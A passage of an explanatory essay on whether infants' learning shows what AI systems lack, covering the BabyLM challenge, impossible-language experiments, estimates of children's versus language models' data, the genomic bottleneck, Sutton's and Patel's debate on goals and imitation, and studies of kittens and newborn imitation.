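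Empiricists dispute the second and fourth steps. A child could learn from indirect evidence, since many other sentences show that "the boy who is smiling" behaves as a unit. A network with no built-in grammar would be a counterexample to the fourth step if it learned the rules from the input a child gets. Ordinary language models are not counterexamples, even if their grammar is good, because they train on far more words than any child hears.

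### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. By age five, children have heard between 6 and 60 million words, according to estimates that Yang and colleagues cite. Only 29% of the standard training text is speech from conversations with children. The rest includes film subtitles, children's stories and Wikipedia articles in simple English.

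The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" and "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) covers 32 models. This round was the first to limit the number of passes through the training text, to about ten. Some models did about as well on BLiMP as Llama 70B, a far larger model. The most effective methods changed the network's design or its training objective. In the smaller track, the winner on language tasks focused training on the hidden words that were hardest for it to predict. In the 100-million-word track, no entry beat the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, which learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one. BabyLM's fourth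 round, in 2026, added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese.

The most popular approach was to order the training text, usually from simple to complex, roughly as a child's input is ordered, but it did not produce the best models. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed this research in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* and found that ordering text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity brought no consistent gain. Ordering it by how it affected the network's own predictions made more difference, but children may not learn that way. These results agree better with Rohde and Plaut's experiments than with Elman's claim that starting small helps.

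Training on the kind of language children hear didn't clearly help either. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take such results as a sign that children and language models learn in different ways. They suggest that children may respond to something transcripts leave out, such as who is speaking.

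### Do the networks pass Chomsky's test?

The best BabyLM model in that review got 81% of BLiMP's pairs right after training on 10 million words, and 86% after 100 million. Individual people agree with the correct answers about 90% of the time. But BLiMP mostly covers common constructions, and the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about rare ones.

Yang and colleagues therefore built a test, PoSH-Bench, from four phenomena that linguists often use to make the argument. These include question formation and the restriction that rules out "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" They trained models on 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three-quarters of them from transcribed speech. Even with 10 million words, neural networks did better than guessing overall. But as the amount of text grew, they improved less than children do. Adding biases based on ideas about human cognition made the models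 better at grammar in general, but didn't consistently help with these four phenomena.

Yang and colleagues consider this evidence against the claim that innate grammar is the only route to such rules. Bazin and colleagues are less convinced, because a standard model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on PoSH-Bench, where guessing would score 50%. On question formation, it hardly beat guessing even with 50 million words. They think the networks have neither refuted nor proved the argument for innate grammar.

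A score of 65% suggests that a child's input contains more indirect evidence than the argument for innate grammar assumes, but children end up with a rule that they apply reliably. The networks' failures do not establish that grammar is innate, because another general-purpose network might succeed, and children have more than text to learn from. The networks' lack of vision is unlikely to fully explain these failures, since blind children learn language too.

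### Languages that no child could learn

Another of Chomsky's objections would apply even if the networks passed every grammar test. Linguists think that some imaginable languages are impossible for people to learn in the normal way, such as one whose rules depend on counting words. Chomsky and others claim that language models can learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones. If so, a network's success with English would be little evidence of how children learn it.

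In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim by training a small version of GPT-2 on altered versions of the BabyLM text. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words, and others used unnatural grammatical rules, such as placing a marker for the verb's ending four words after the verb. The models needed fewer training steps to predict the next word well in ordinary English than in the altered versions.

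Critics replied that the averages hide the important cases. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that the models learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English. The hardest was a random shuffle, which is difficult for any learner because it has little order to learn. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) also argues that language models fail to separate possible from impossible languages. The linguist Tim Hunter objected that Kallini and colleagues had not compared their counting rules with rules based on phrases, the contrast that matters most to Chomsky's view.

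A newer paper, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), found a bigger difference. The final prediction error of a small GPT-2 was about twice as high on reversed English as on normal English, and almost as high on a language with an unnatural rule for negation. Reversing a sentence removes no information, so a perfect predictor would do equally well in both directions. But these runs lasted fewer than 200 training steps, too short to show what the models could eventually learn.

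The strongest form of Chomsky's claim, that language models learn all languages equally easily, is therefore false for the models tested. But there is good support for the weaker claim that they can learn some languages children probably could not. This makes them doubtful models of how children learn, though being able to learn extra kinds of patterns would hardly handicap a general intelligence.

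### Beyond nouns and grammar

Networks trained on child-scale data have learned to link common nouns to familiar scenes and to recognise most ordinary grammatical errors. They have learned much less about the world the words describe. On a test of everyday physical and social knowledge, most models in the third BabyLM round scored between 50% and 55%, hardly better than guessing. One study from the accompanying workshop tested whether models detect when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children.

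They also lack the ability to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which makes large language models so flexible. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing the models by prompting alone, without extra training for each task, but concluded that models trained on so little text do not reliably develop this ability. They cite evidence that the necessary mechanism develops only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion words or word fragments, at least 25 times BabyLM's limit. Repeated passes through the text do not seem to make up for the difference. This gap matters more to the argument about AGI than a few missed rules of grammar, because a child's general intelligence consists largely of the ability to learn new things quickly.

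## How little data infants need, and what evolution supplies

Children learn to handle unfamiliar tasks after hearing far less language than any large language model is trained on. They may learn more from each word, or they may draw on another source of information, such as their senses or genes.

### Counting words

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most roughly a million words a month. Children who hear little language get about a tenth of that. A 20-year-old who has read two or three books a week for years might have taken in 400 million words.

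Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on 500 billion tokens. By 2026, the largest published training sets for open models had reached about 40 trillion tokens, according to the essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026). At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is 30 trillion words.

| Person | Words heard or read | Model's text compared with the person's |
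|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little language | 6 million | 5,000,000 times as much |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 500,000 times as much |
| 20-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 75,000 times as much |

Some of this gap comes from how people measure it. Frank points out that researchers give language models complex reasoning problems but children simple tasks with plenty of help. But even a child from the first row can learn the rules of a new board game at school, and adults pass most of the tests that researchers set for models.

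Developers have also had little reason to use less text, because there was so much of it. The essay notes that training on the same text four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much. This reduces the text needed by nearly a factor of four, which is tiny next to a factor of 75,000.

### Counting bytes

Yann LeCun reached the opposite result by counting what a child sees. In a 2024 talk at Harvard, he multiplied the number of fibres in the two optic nerves by the data each one carries and by the 16,000 hours that a child is awake in its first four years:

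2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

For a language model he assumed 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each:

10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

On these figures, a four-year-old has taken in about 57 times as much data as the model.

The weakest number is the 10 bytes per second. The study behind *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006) measured the signals of retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, in guinea pigs. According to Live Science, the 100,000 cells in a guinea pig's retina send about 875,000 bits per second, or just under 9 bits each. A human retina has about ten times as many cells, so it would send roughly 10 million bits per second. That is closer to 10 *bits* per fibre than 10 bytes. The two eyes also see mostly the same things, and the essay counts the second eye as adding only a fifth.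 With both corrections, a four-year-old's total becomes:

1.2 × 10⁷ bits per second × 5.76 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁴ bits ≈ 8.6 × 10¹³ bytes

A training set of 40 trillion tokens takes up 8 × 10¹³ bytes, about as much as the child's visual data. LeCun has since lowered his claim. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he puts both the child's visual data and all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes.

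The total also depends on where in the visual system one measures it. *The restless brain* estimates that 10¹⁰ bits per second reach the retina, 10⁶ leave it, and only 10⁴ arrive at the input layer of the visual cortex. At that rate, four years of vision come to about 7 × 10¹⁰ bytes, or a thousandth of the model's text. So the child's visual data could be 57 times the size of a training set or a thousandth of it, depending on the point of measurement and the other assumptions.

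Frank and LeCun disagree because Frank counts words and LeCun counts visual data. A word is somebody else's summary, while most of what the eye sends repeats what it sent a moment earlier. Because of this repetition, most frames from a child's head camera added little to what Orhan and Lake's networks learned. LeCun's argument still has some merit, since a child who hears "zebra" at the zoo already knows about animals, legs and stripes, and a model trained only on text has to work out what those are from other words.

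The volume of visual data can't be the main reason that people need so few words, though. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, commented on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* that vision probably supplies over 99% of the brain's sensory data. Yet people born blind are as capable as anyone else at things that don't require sight. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in much less language than hearing people but are no less intelligent. LeCun's defenders could answer that a blind child learns about solid objects by touch, but that would mean that what matters is having some experience of objects, with the number of bytes mattering little.

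### What a learner already has

A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, whereas self-driving cars have needed many lifetimes of driving data. The essay calls this comparison unfair because the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning about roads, objects and other people.

An experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues in 2018 shows how much such background knowledge can contribute. They had people play a simple platform game, then changed how it looked. In some versions, plain blocks replaced the keys and monsters. In others, background textures disguised the ladders, or the picture was turned on its side. When the main visual clues were all masked at once, people needed over 20 minutes instead of under 2, and they explored almost at random. Dubey and colleagues also tested a learning algorithm on a smaller game. It hardly slowed down when most of these clues were removed,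 because it had never used them. The experiment can't separate what the players had learned from what they had inherited.

The human brain is also much larger than current models, if a synapse is comparable to a weight, and larger networks need less data. A formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to language models in 2022 gives an idea of how much less:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the prediction error, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains however large the network and its data are, and A, B, α and β are constants. The researchers estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

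The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of computation, the error is lowest when α times the second term equals β times the third, which makes the second term 0.28/0.34 = 0.82 times as large as the third. An infinitely large network would have no second term, so it could reach the same error with a third term 1.82 times as large. This would reduce the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

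Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that making today's models bigger cannot close a gap of many thousands. That seems right for models that learn the same way as those DeepMind measured. But the formula does not apply to networks with a different learning method or a better starting point, and the human brain may have both.

### Animals that hardly need to learn

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that clever learning explains much less of it than AI researchers suppose. Developers trained one system for answering questions about pictures on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every waking second for nearly eight months to get that many.

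Many AI researchers reply that infants learn mostly without labels. Zador answers that learning without labels would still be too slow for many animals. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

Zador also explains why evolution would favour this. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If both reach the same final level, the first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and they can breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay only if it leads to a higher final level, for instance because the environment changes too quickly for evolution to keep up.

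Zador acknowledges that humans are an exception, because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. Digging a burrow also requires far less than general intelligence. Zador responds that nobody has found a fundamental principle in the human brain that is missing from a mouse's. Language and abstract reasoning arrived very late in evolution, so they may have been a fairly small addition to abilities that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. If so, an infant's few years of learning are only the last part of a much longer process, and the premise that infants reach general intelligence by learning leaves out most of that process.

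### Inborn knowledge and inborn ways of learning

Innate *content* is inborn knowledge, such as knowing that solid objects do not pass through each other, while innate *machinery* is an inborn way of learning. Zador gives the example of rat pups. When they first explore outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus immediately begin to map the place. The ability to make such maps is innate, but the pups have to learn each map.

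The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants are born with "core knowledge", a few systems for understanding things such as objects, people's actions, number and space. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving from side to side behind a block that hid all but its two ends. Once the infants lost interest, the researchers took the block away and showed them either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests that they had expected a whole rod. When the rod had stood still behind the block, infants showed no such preference. So infants of this age seem to assume that parts that move together belong together. Researchers wrote a similar assumption into the Zero-shot World Model's procedure for finding objects.

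It is less clear whether that assumption is innate. When Alan Slater and colleagues repeated the experiment with newborns in 1990, the newborns looked longer at the whole rod, as if they had seen two separate pieces before. In 2006 Eloisa Valenza and colleagues moved the rod in visible jumps, which newborns may find easier to see, and these newborns seemed to expect a whole rod. The assumption may be present at birth, but a few hours or days of seeing could also contribute. In either case, it is much simpler than a full concept of an object.

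Gary Marcus makes a similar argument about AI. In 2017 DeepMind reported that a program had mastered Go "without human knowledge". Marcus objected that its designers had given it the rules, a method for searching possible moves and a convolutional network. He regards convolution as an example of how useful built-in structure can be, and he wants designers to build in much more, including ways to represent objects, places, causes and abstract variables.

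Later experiments with transformers partly support Marcus. In 2020 Google researchers trained image transformers that had almost none of this built-in structure. When trained on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, the transformers did worse than comparable CNNs, but after pretraining on 300 million photographs they did as well or better. So learning can replace this piece of built-in structure, but only with a great deal of data. A company can often collect the extra photographs, but an infant is limited to what it sees. These results concern only convolution, and don't show that built-in concepts of causes or variables would help as much.

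### Six billion bits for a hundred trillion synapses

The size of the genome limits how much innate content there can be. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take four forms, which is two bits, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses. Identifying which of the brain's 86 billion neurons a synapse connects to takes about 36 bits, so a complete list of connections would need about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, which also has to encode the rest of the body.

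A very simple animal's genome is large enough to list every connection between its neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Naming the two neurons at every synapse would take around 120,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million bits.

A large brain has to grow from rules. A rule such as "cells in this layer connect to the nearest cells in the next layer" takes few bits and can produce billions of connections. Genes can determine how many cells of each type there are, which regions send fibres to which others, how synapses change with experience and what counts as a reward. They can also specify a few small circuits quite exactly, such as the one that makes mice react defensively to a looming shape. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles that head for the sea. The calculation therefore leaves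 room for innate content, but not for a large innate store of unrelated facts.

Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. He and his colleagues tested its effects in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a much larger network, rather than storing those weights directly. Each unit in the large network had a short binary label. The genomic network took the labels of two units as input and produced the weight of the connection between them.

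For example, 1,000 units with a connection between every pair need a million weights. Ten binary digits are enough to give each unit its own label. A genomic network with 20 inputs, 30 hidden units and one output has only 661 weights and biases, about 1,500 times fewer than the large network has. It can't produce every possible set of a million weights, so the weights it does produce have to follow regular patterns.

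The researchers adjusted the two networks in nested loops, with the inner loop representing learning during an animal's life and the outer loop representing evolution. On tasks such as recognising images and playing video games, they could compress some networks by several orders of magnitude. Before any further training, the networks that came out of the bottleneck often performed almost as well as fully trained ones. In experiments with harder tasks, but not simple ones, they also learned new tasks faster. Zador and his colleagues think the bottleneck forces the weights into simple circuits with more than one use.

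This shows that a small genome could in principle give a newborn substantial abilities. It is weaker evidence about how evolution did so, because the researchers compressed weights that already worked from training, whereas parents cannot pass on what they have learned through their genes. Evolution has to find good wiring rules by trial and error over many generations. Dupoux and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which an outer process sets a learner's starting state and the learner then adapts to its surroundings.

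### A brain that learns from scratch

Byrnes accepts that genes cannot specify each of the brain's connections, but he attributes much more to learning than Zador does. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026) suggests that over 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, cerebellum and striatum, is useless at birth and becomes useful only through learning. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes this second part as a mostly hardwired system that sets the goals and rewards for the first.

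In Byrnes's account, the cortex is born with learning rules, a large-scale layout and settings such as how fast each area learns. The brainstem has innate content as well, so the mind is not a blank slate. He imagines a bird that is born able to judge whether a song sounds right but has to learn by trial and error how to sing it. He objects that Zador treats the brain as a single unit, even though the innate behaviours could come from the brainstem while the cortex learns from scratch.

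The best-known evidence for a flexible cortex comes from the rerouting experiments that gave Andrew Ng hope for a single learning algorithm. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's group at MIT reported on ferrets whose optic fibres they had redirected soon after birth, so that signals from the eye reached the auditory cortex. Neurons there came to respond to edges at particular angles and formed a map like the one in the visual cortex. The researchers also trained ferrets to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light. When shown a light that only the rewired pathway could process, the ferrets went the way they had been trained to go for a light.

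People's brains can reassign tissue too. In 2011 Lore Thaler and colleagues scanned two blind men who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. The echoes activated parts of the cortex that normally process vision.

Supporters of specialised innate modules argue that the tissue was not fully interchangeable, because the map in the ferrets' auditory cortex was less orderly than a normal one and the ferrets saw less sharply with it. They add that the same functions end up in the same places in nearly everyone. People with damage to the area for faces also have lasting trouble recognising faces, although a general learning system might be expected to relearn the skill elsewhere in the brain. Defenders of learning reply that an area's function could depend on which nerves reach it, and that destroying a circuit also destroys whatever it has learned.

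Experiments with faces test this more directly. Zador cites an experiment in which monkeys raised without seeing any faces preferred faces when they first saw them. But in 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues found that monkeys raised this way did not develop the usual face areas in the cortex, and looked more at hands than at faces. The two experiments conflict on whether the preference is innate. The second is good evidence that monkeys need to see faces before their cortex can specialise in them.

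Evidence from young infants is hard to interpret. Byrnes points out that a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds, so even the visual categories that the Dublin group found at two months could have been learned. He is also cautious about experiments on newborns. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, since newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music.

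The wiring of the cerebellum is a stronger point in Byrnes's favour. The cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny cells that mix incoming signals, and he thinks their exact connections are random at a small scale. The genome is far too small to set each connection, and in fruit flies the equivalent connections differ even between genetically identical animals. If the mixture is random, the cells that receive it have to learn what it means. This argument works well for the cerebellum but less well for the cortex as a whole, where randomly wired cells may sit alongside more orderly circuits.

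Byrnes says most of his confidence in his hypothesis comes from how many facts about the brain it lets him explain. That is a reason to take it seriously, but other theories might explain the same facts. The rewiring experiments show that the input to the cortex strongly influences what it does, but the cortex could still start out with something useful in it.

### Pretraining as "crappy evolution"

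If infants owe a lot to evolution, a model's huge training set may make up for the evolution it never had. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, suggested this to Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* (2025). A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, too soon to have learned how. Engineers don't know how to rerun evolution, so they train a network to imitate the internet as a starting point. Karpathy therefore calls pretraining "crappy evolution." He thinks the result is less like an animal than a ghost, a different kind of intelligence that imitates people.

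Patel objected that the genome is too small to be anything like a model's weights. He put the genome at 3 gigabytes, a figure that counts each DNA letter as a whole byte, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. He thought evolution supplied the learning algorithm and the equivalent of training happens during life. Karpathy largely agreed. He said pretraining fills the network with knowledge and also builds circuits that let it pick up new patterns from a prompt. He would like to keep these circuits and remove much of the knowledge.

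The comparison with evolution works much better for the circuits, because they are a kind of machinery. BabyLM's small models hardly have these circuits, which seem to require billions of words to form. An experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026), described in the sample efficiency essay, suggests that the words themselves may not be essential. They first trained a transformer on 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple artificial rules, with a different hidden rule for each sequence. When they moved on to ordinary training data, such as web text, the network learned 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. The artificial patterns also prepared the network better than ten times as much web text did. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the network's attention weights, so those weights probably held what the network had learned about finding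 hidden rules.

A network can evidently acquire useful mechanisms from data that contain no facts about the world, as an animal might acquire them from its genes. But learning 1.6 times as fast is a small step towards matching a child.

Patel's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that if pretraining replaced evolution, a pretrained model should learn new skills about as quickly as a person does. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he writes that companies instead hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill, even for tasks such as polishing a Word file. The essay on sample efficiency replies that leading models can already use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its instructions once. Both claims can be true, because a pretrained model can learn quickly within a conversation if the new task resembles its training data, and still need an enormous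 number of examples to learn a skill through changes to its weights.

### Skills too new for evolution

Ilya Sutskever doubts that evolution's preparation explains why people learn so well. In the November 2025 interview with Patel, he accepted that it may explain a lot about sight, hearing and movement. He recalled that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his time at home and seen few different things. But our distant ancestors did not need mathematics or computer programming. He reasons that if people also learn these reliably, they "might have just better machine learning, period".

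Sutskever's argument still leaves a role for evolution, because a better learning method must also have evolved. In effect, he is arguing that infants inherit a way of learning rather than detailed knowledge. This fits the genome calculation, because the instructions for a learning method could be short. It also fits Byrnes's theory, in which the cortex starts with rules for learning and no knowledge.

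New skills can still depend on abilities that evolved for other purposes. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, yet reading uses roughly the same patch of visual cortex in nearly everyone. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene thinks that reading takes over circuits that evolved for recognising other shapes. Mathematics might similarly build on an inborn sense of quantity and space, and programming on language and planning. But the inherited abilities would have to be very general to explain how people learn such different subjects, and abilities that general are hard to distinguish from a good method of learning.

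It is also uncertain how much better people's way of learning is. A fair comparison would have to remove the advantage of earlier experience, and the closest attempts use video games. EfficientZero V2, a reinforcement learning system from 2024, learns a model of each game and uses it to plan ahead. It started with no earlier training and played each of 26 Atari games for about two hours. Its average score was then above the human baseline, and it beat the human score in 15 of the games. In Private Eye, where a player must explore for long periods between rewards, it scored 100 points, compared with a human baseline of about 70,000.

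These scores suggest that known methods can learn quickly when rewards are frequent and the world is small. Where these methods fail, people may succeed by using knowledge from outside the game, as they did in Dubey's experiment, or by exploring better. Byrnes adds that such systems get much of their practice from imagined or replayed play. He thinks this should count as experience, because a person replaying a memory is not taking in anything new at the same time.

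Sutskever's claim is therefore plausible but unproven. If he is right, the data gap is good news for deep learning in the long run, because engineers could copy a general learning principle without reconstructing millions of years of inherited knowledge. He told Patel that he has opinions about what the principle is but could not discuss them freely.

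## Acting, pursuing goals and learning from other people

A network trained on head-camera video learns from a dataset recorded before training begins, whereas an infant's data depend on what the infant does. If an infant drops a spoon, it sees the spoon fall, and if it babbles, somebody may answer. Critics of the second premise think this matters at least as much as the amount of data. They argue that infants learn by acting, pursuing goals and dealing with people who respond to them, and that a fixed dataset can't replace any of this.

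### Kittens on a carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether an animal has to move by itself to learn to use its eyes. They raised kittens in the dark and brought them out in pairs for three hours a day. One kitten walked around a small carousel. The other rode on the opposite side, and a linkage moved it whenever the first moved, so the two saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, but those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

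In a 1970 follow-up, Hein, Held and a colleague let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens later passed the cliff test when using the eye they had walked with and failed it when using the other. General weakness or fear could not explain the difference, because the same kittens passed with one eye and failed with the other.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the original experiment. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the passive kittens had simply paid less attention. They gave some passive kittens toy cars to watch, and these kittens learned to judge depth without walking.

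A network that learns from a child's video is like the passenger kittens, in that somebody else chose every movement. The Zero-shot World Model still learned to judge depth and to predict the immediate effects of a push. It may have done better than the kittens because gradient descent uses every frame in the dataset, while a bored kitten can ignore what it sees.

Passive prediction has done much less to teach control of a body. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Karen Adolph and colleagues filmed infants aged 12 to 19 months at play. The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour, which the Daily Mail's *Mini marathons* converted to 14,208 steps and 102 falls a day by assuming six hours of play. New walkers went farther and faster than experienced crawlers and fell about as often, which may be why infants give up crawling just when they are good at it. Watching someone else walk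 could not replace this practice, because it does not reveal the signals to the muscles or the feeling of losing balance.

Dupoux and colleagues point out that a learner who only observes also has trouble separating causes from coincidences. An infant who sees a lamp come on whenever a parent enters the room can press the switch to find out what controls it. A language model can learn what switches do without pressing one, because text records the results of many other people's actions, but this doesn't work well for a new machine that nobody has written about.

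### Sutton on goals

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, goes further. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that large language models are the wrong starting point for general intelligence. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
2. A goal makes some actions better than others, and a learner finds out which by trying them.
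3. A language model learns what a person would say, and does not learn what will happen as a result of saying it.
4. So nothing in its normal use tells it whether it said the right thing, and it has no basis for continuing to learn.

Sutton thinks that infants wave their hands and move their eyes to see what happens, and that nobody shows them the correct muscle movements. "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature," he told Patel. He regards school as an exception that comes later, and language as a thin layer on top of abilities that people share with other animals. He thinks that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

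Sutton wants to build an agent that learns throughout its life from one stream of sensations, actions and rewards. It would have a policy for choosing actions, a perception system for keeping track of its situation, a model of what its actions lead to, and a value function that estimates how well things are going. The value function helps with distant goals, through a method called temporal difference learning:

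V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the value of the current situation, V(s′) is the value of the next one, r is any reward received in between, γ makes later rewards count for less, and α is the step size. Suppose a chess player estimates the chance of winning at 0.5, captures a bishop and raises the estimate to 0.7. With no reward yet and γ set to 1, the term in brackets equals 0.2. This rise reinforces the capture immediately, rather than at the end of the game. If α is 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position also rises, to 0.52.

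Sutton accepts learning by prediction, but he objects to treating predictions of human speech as knowledge of the world. He wants the agent's model of the world to learn from everything the agent senses, of which rewards would be only a small part. A network that predicts the next video frame therefore already does some of this, although it doesn't identify which changes its own actions caused.

It is also unclear how much infants pursue goals. Adolph told Chodosh (2019) that they are less goal-directed than researchers assume. When a caregiver wasn't playing with them, they took about 4,000 steps an hour, apparently to entertain themselves. This is compatible with Sutton's view, because he would also reward an agent for understanding its surroundings better. But that reward makes pursuing a goal much more similar to learning to predict.

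### Imitation and culture

Patel objected that no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors, so a theory of human intelligence should explain what makes people special. He gave the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of hunting seals in the Arctic, which takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely. No one could work them all out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders and perhaps make small improvements. Sutton accepted the example but still called imitation a small addition to trial-and-error learning and prediction.

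In a later essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel also denied that imitation and reinforcement learning are fundamentally different. He suggested that predicting the next word is reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one word and the reward depends on how well the model predicted that word.

Imitation is much faster than trial and error, but it requires someone to have produced a good answer already. Suppose a model gives the correct word a probability of 1%. By trial and error, it would produce that word about once in 100 attempts and get no reward for the rest. In ordinary training, which works by imitation, it sees the correct word every time and can raise that word's probability immediately.

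Patel is more persuasive when he argues that imitation makes later trial and error possible. By 2025, reinforcement learning had helped language models reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A network that started from random weights would almost never have produced a correct solution to reward. DeepMind's AlphaGo also began by learning from human games, then beat the best human players at Go. Its successor AlphaZero learned without human games and became stronger, so Patel expects the best systems to eventually do without human data, but he sees no reason that the first AGI has to.

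Sutton gave two answers in the interview. The first was that mathematics is a special case, because it consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas facts about the physical world have to come from experience. The second was that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be harmful, but in practice researchers who do so have always become attached to it and lost to those with more scalable methods. The second answer is a prediction about researchers, and gives no reason to think a pretrained model couldn't go on to learn from experience.

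### Do newborns imitate?

Patel said that children watch people and try to say the same words. When Sutton asked about the first six months of life, Patel answered that even then babies try to make the same mouth shapes as their mothers. Psychologists have disagreed since 1977 about whether infants that young can imitate.

*Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates* (Meltzoff and Moore, 1977) reported that infants could copy gestures at two to three weeks old. In the first experiment, an adult showed six infants three mouth movements and a finger movement, and judges who had not seen the adult guessed from video which gesture each infant was copying. In the second, 12 infants sucked on a pacifier while they watched, so that the adult could not adjust the demonstration to what they did. Once the pacifier was removed, the infants stuck out their tongues more often after seeing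 the adult do so than after seeing the adult open their mouth. Meltzoff and Moore concluded that newborns can match facial movements they see to movements of their own faces, which they can feel but not see.

In a much larger test, Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, showed 106 infants nine gestures and two moving objects at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks of age. They compared each response with the same infant's behaviour during the other ten displays. Infants stuck out their tongues at an adult who did so, but just as often at one who opened her mouth or made a happy or sad face. In 14 of the 36 combinations of gesture and age, infants made the matching gesture more often than they did during at least one other display, but they never made it more often than during all the others. An experiment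 that compared a gesture with only one other display could therefore easily have appeared to show imitation.

Meltzoff and others criticised the methods of that study, and Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019) reported in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* that 42 newborns up to three days old did imitate. In *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?* (2021), Jacqueline Davis, who had worked on the 2016 study, and colleagues combined 336 results from 33 groups of newborns and found a fairly large average effect. The researchers' affiliation explained why the results varied so much, but none of 13 differences in method did. Either some laboratories do something important that nobody has identified, or the effect comes from flexible choices in collecting and analysing the data.

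Innate imitation is therefore doubtful. This doubt supports Sutton's argument about the first months but does little to weaken Patel's argument about culture, because Oostenbroek and colleagues think imitation begins at around 6 to 8 months, long before a child could learn to hunt.

A child learning from other people sees their arms from the outside and has to work out which of its own movements would have the same effect. A language model doesn't have this problem, because the text it learns from is already in the form it produces. Dupoux and colleagues note that robot engineers avoid the problem by having people steer the robot's own body by remote control, which limits how many skills they can teach it.

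### A speaker in the room

Infants normally lose the ability to tell many foreign speech sounds apart before their first birthday. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu tried to reverse this in American infants about 9 months old (*Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, 2003). Over four weeks, the infants attended 12 sessions of 25 minutes in which Mandarin speakers read to them, played with toys, looked them in the eye and used their names. They heard about 33,000 Mandarin syllables on average. A control group had the same kind of sessions in English.

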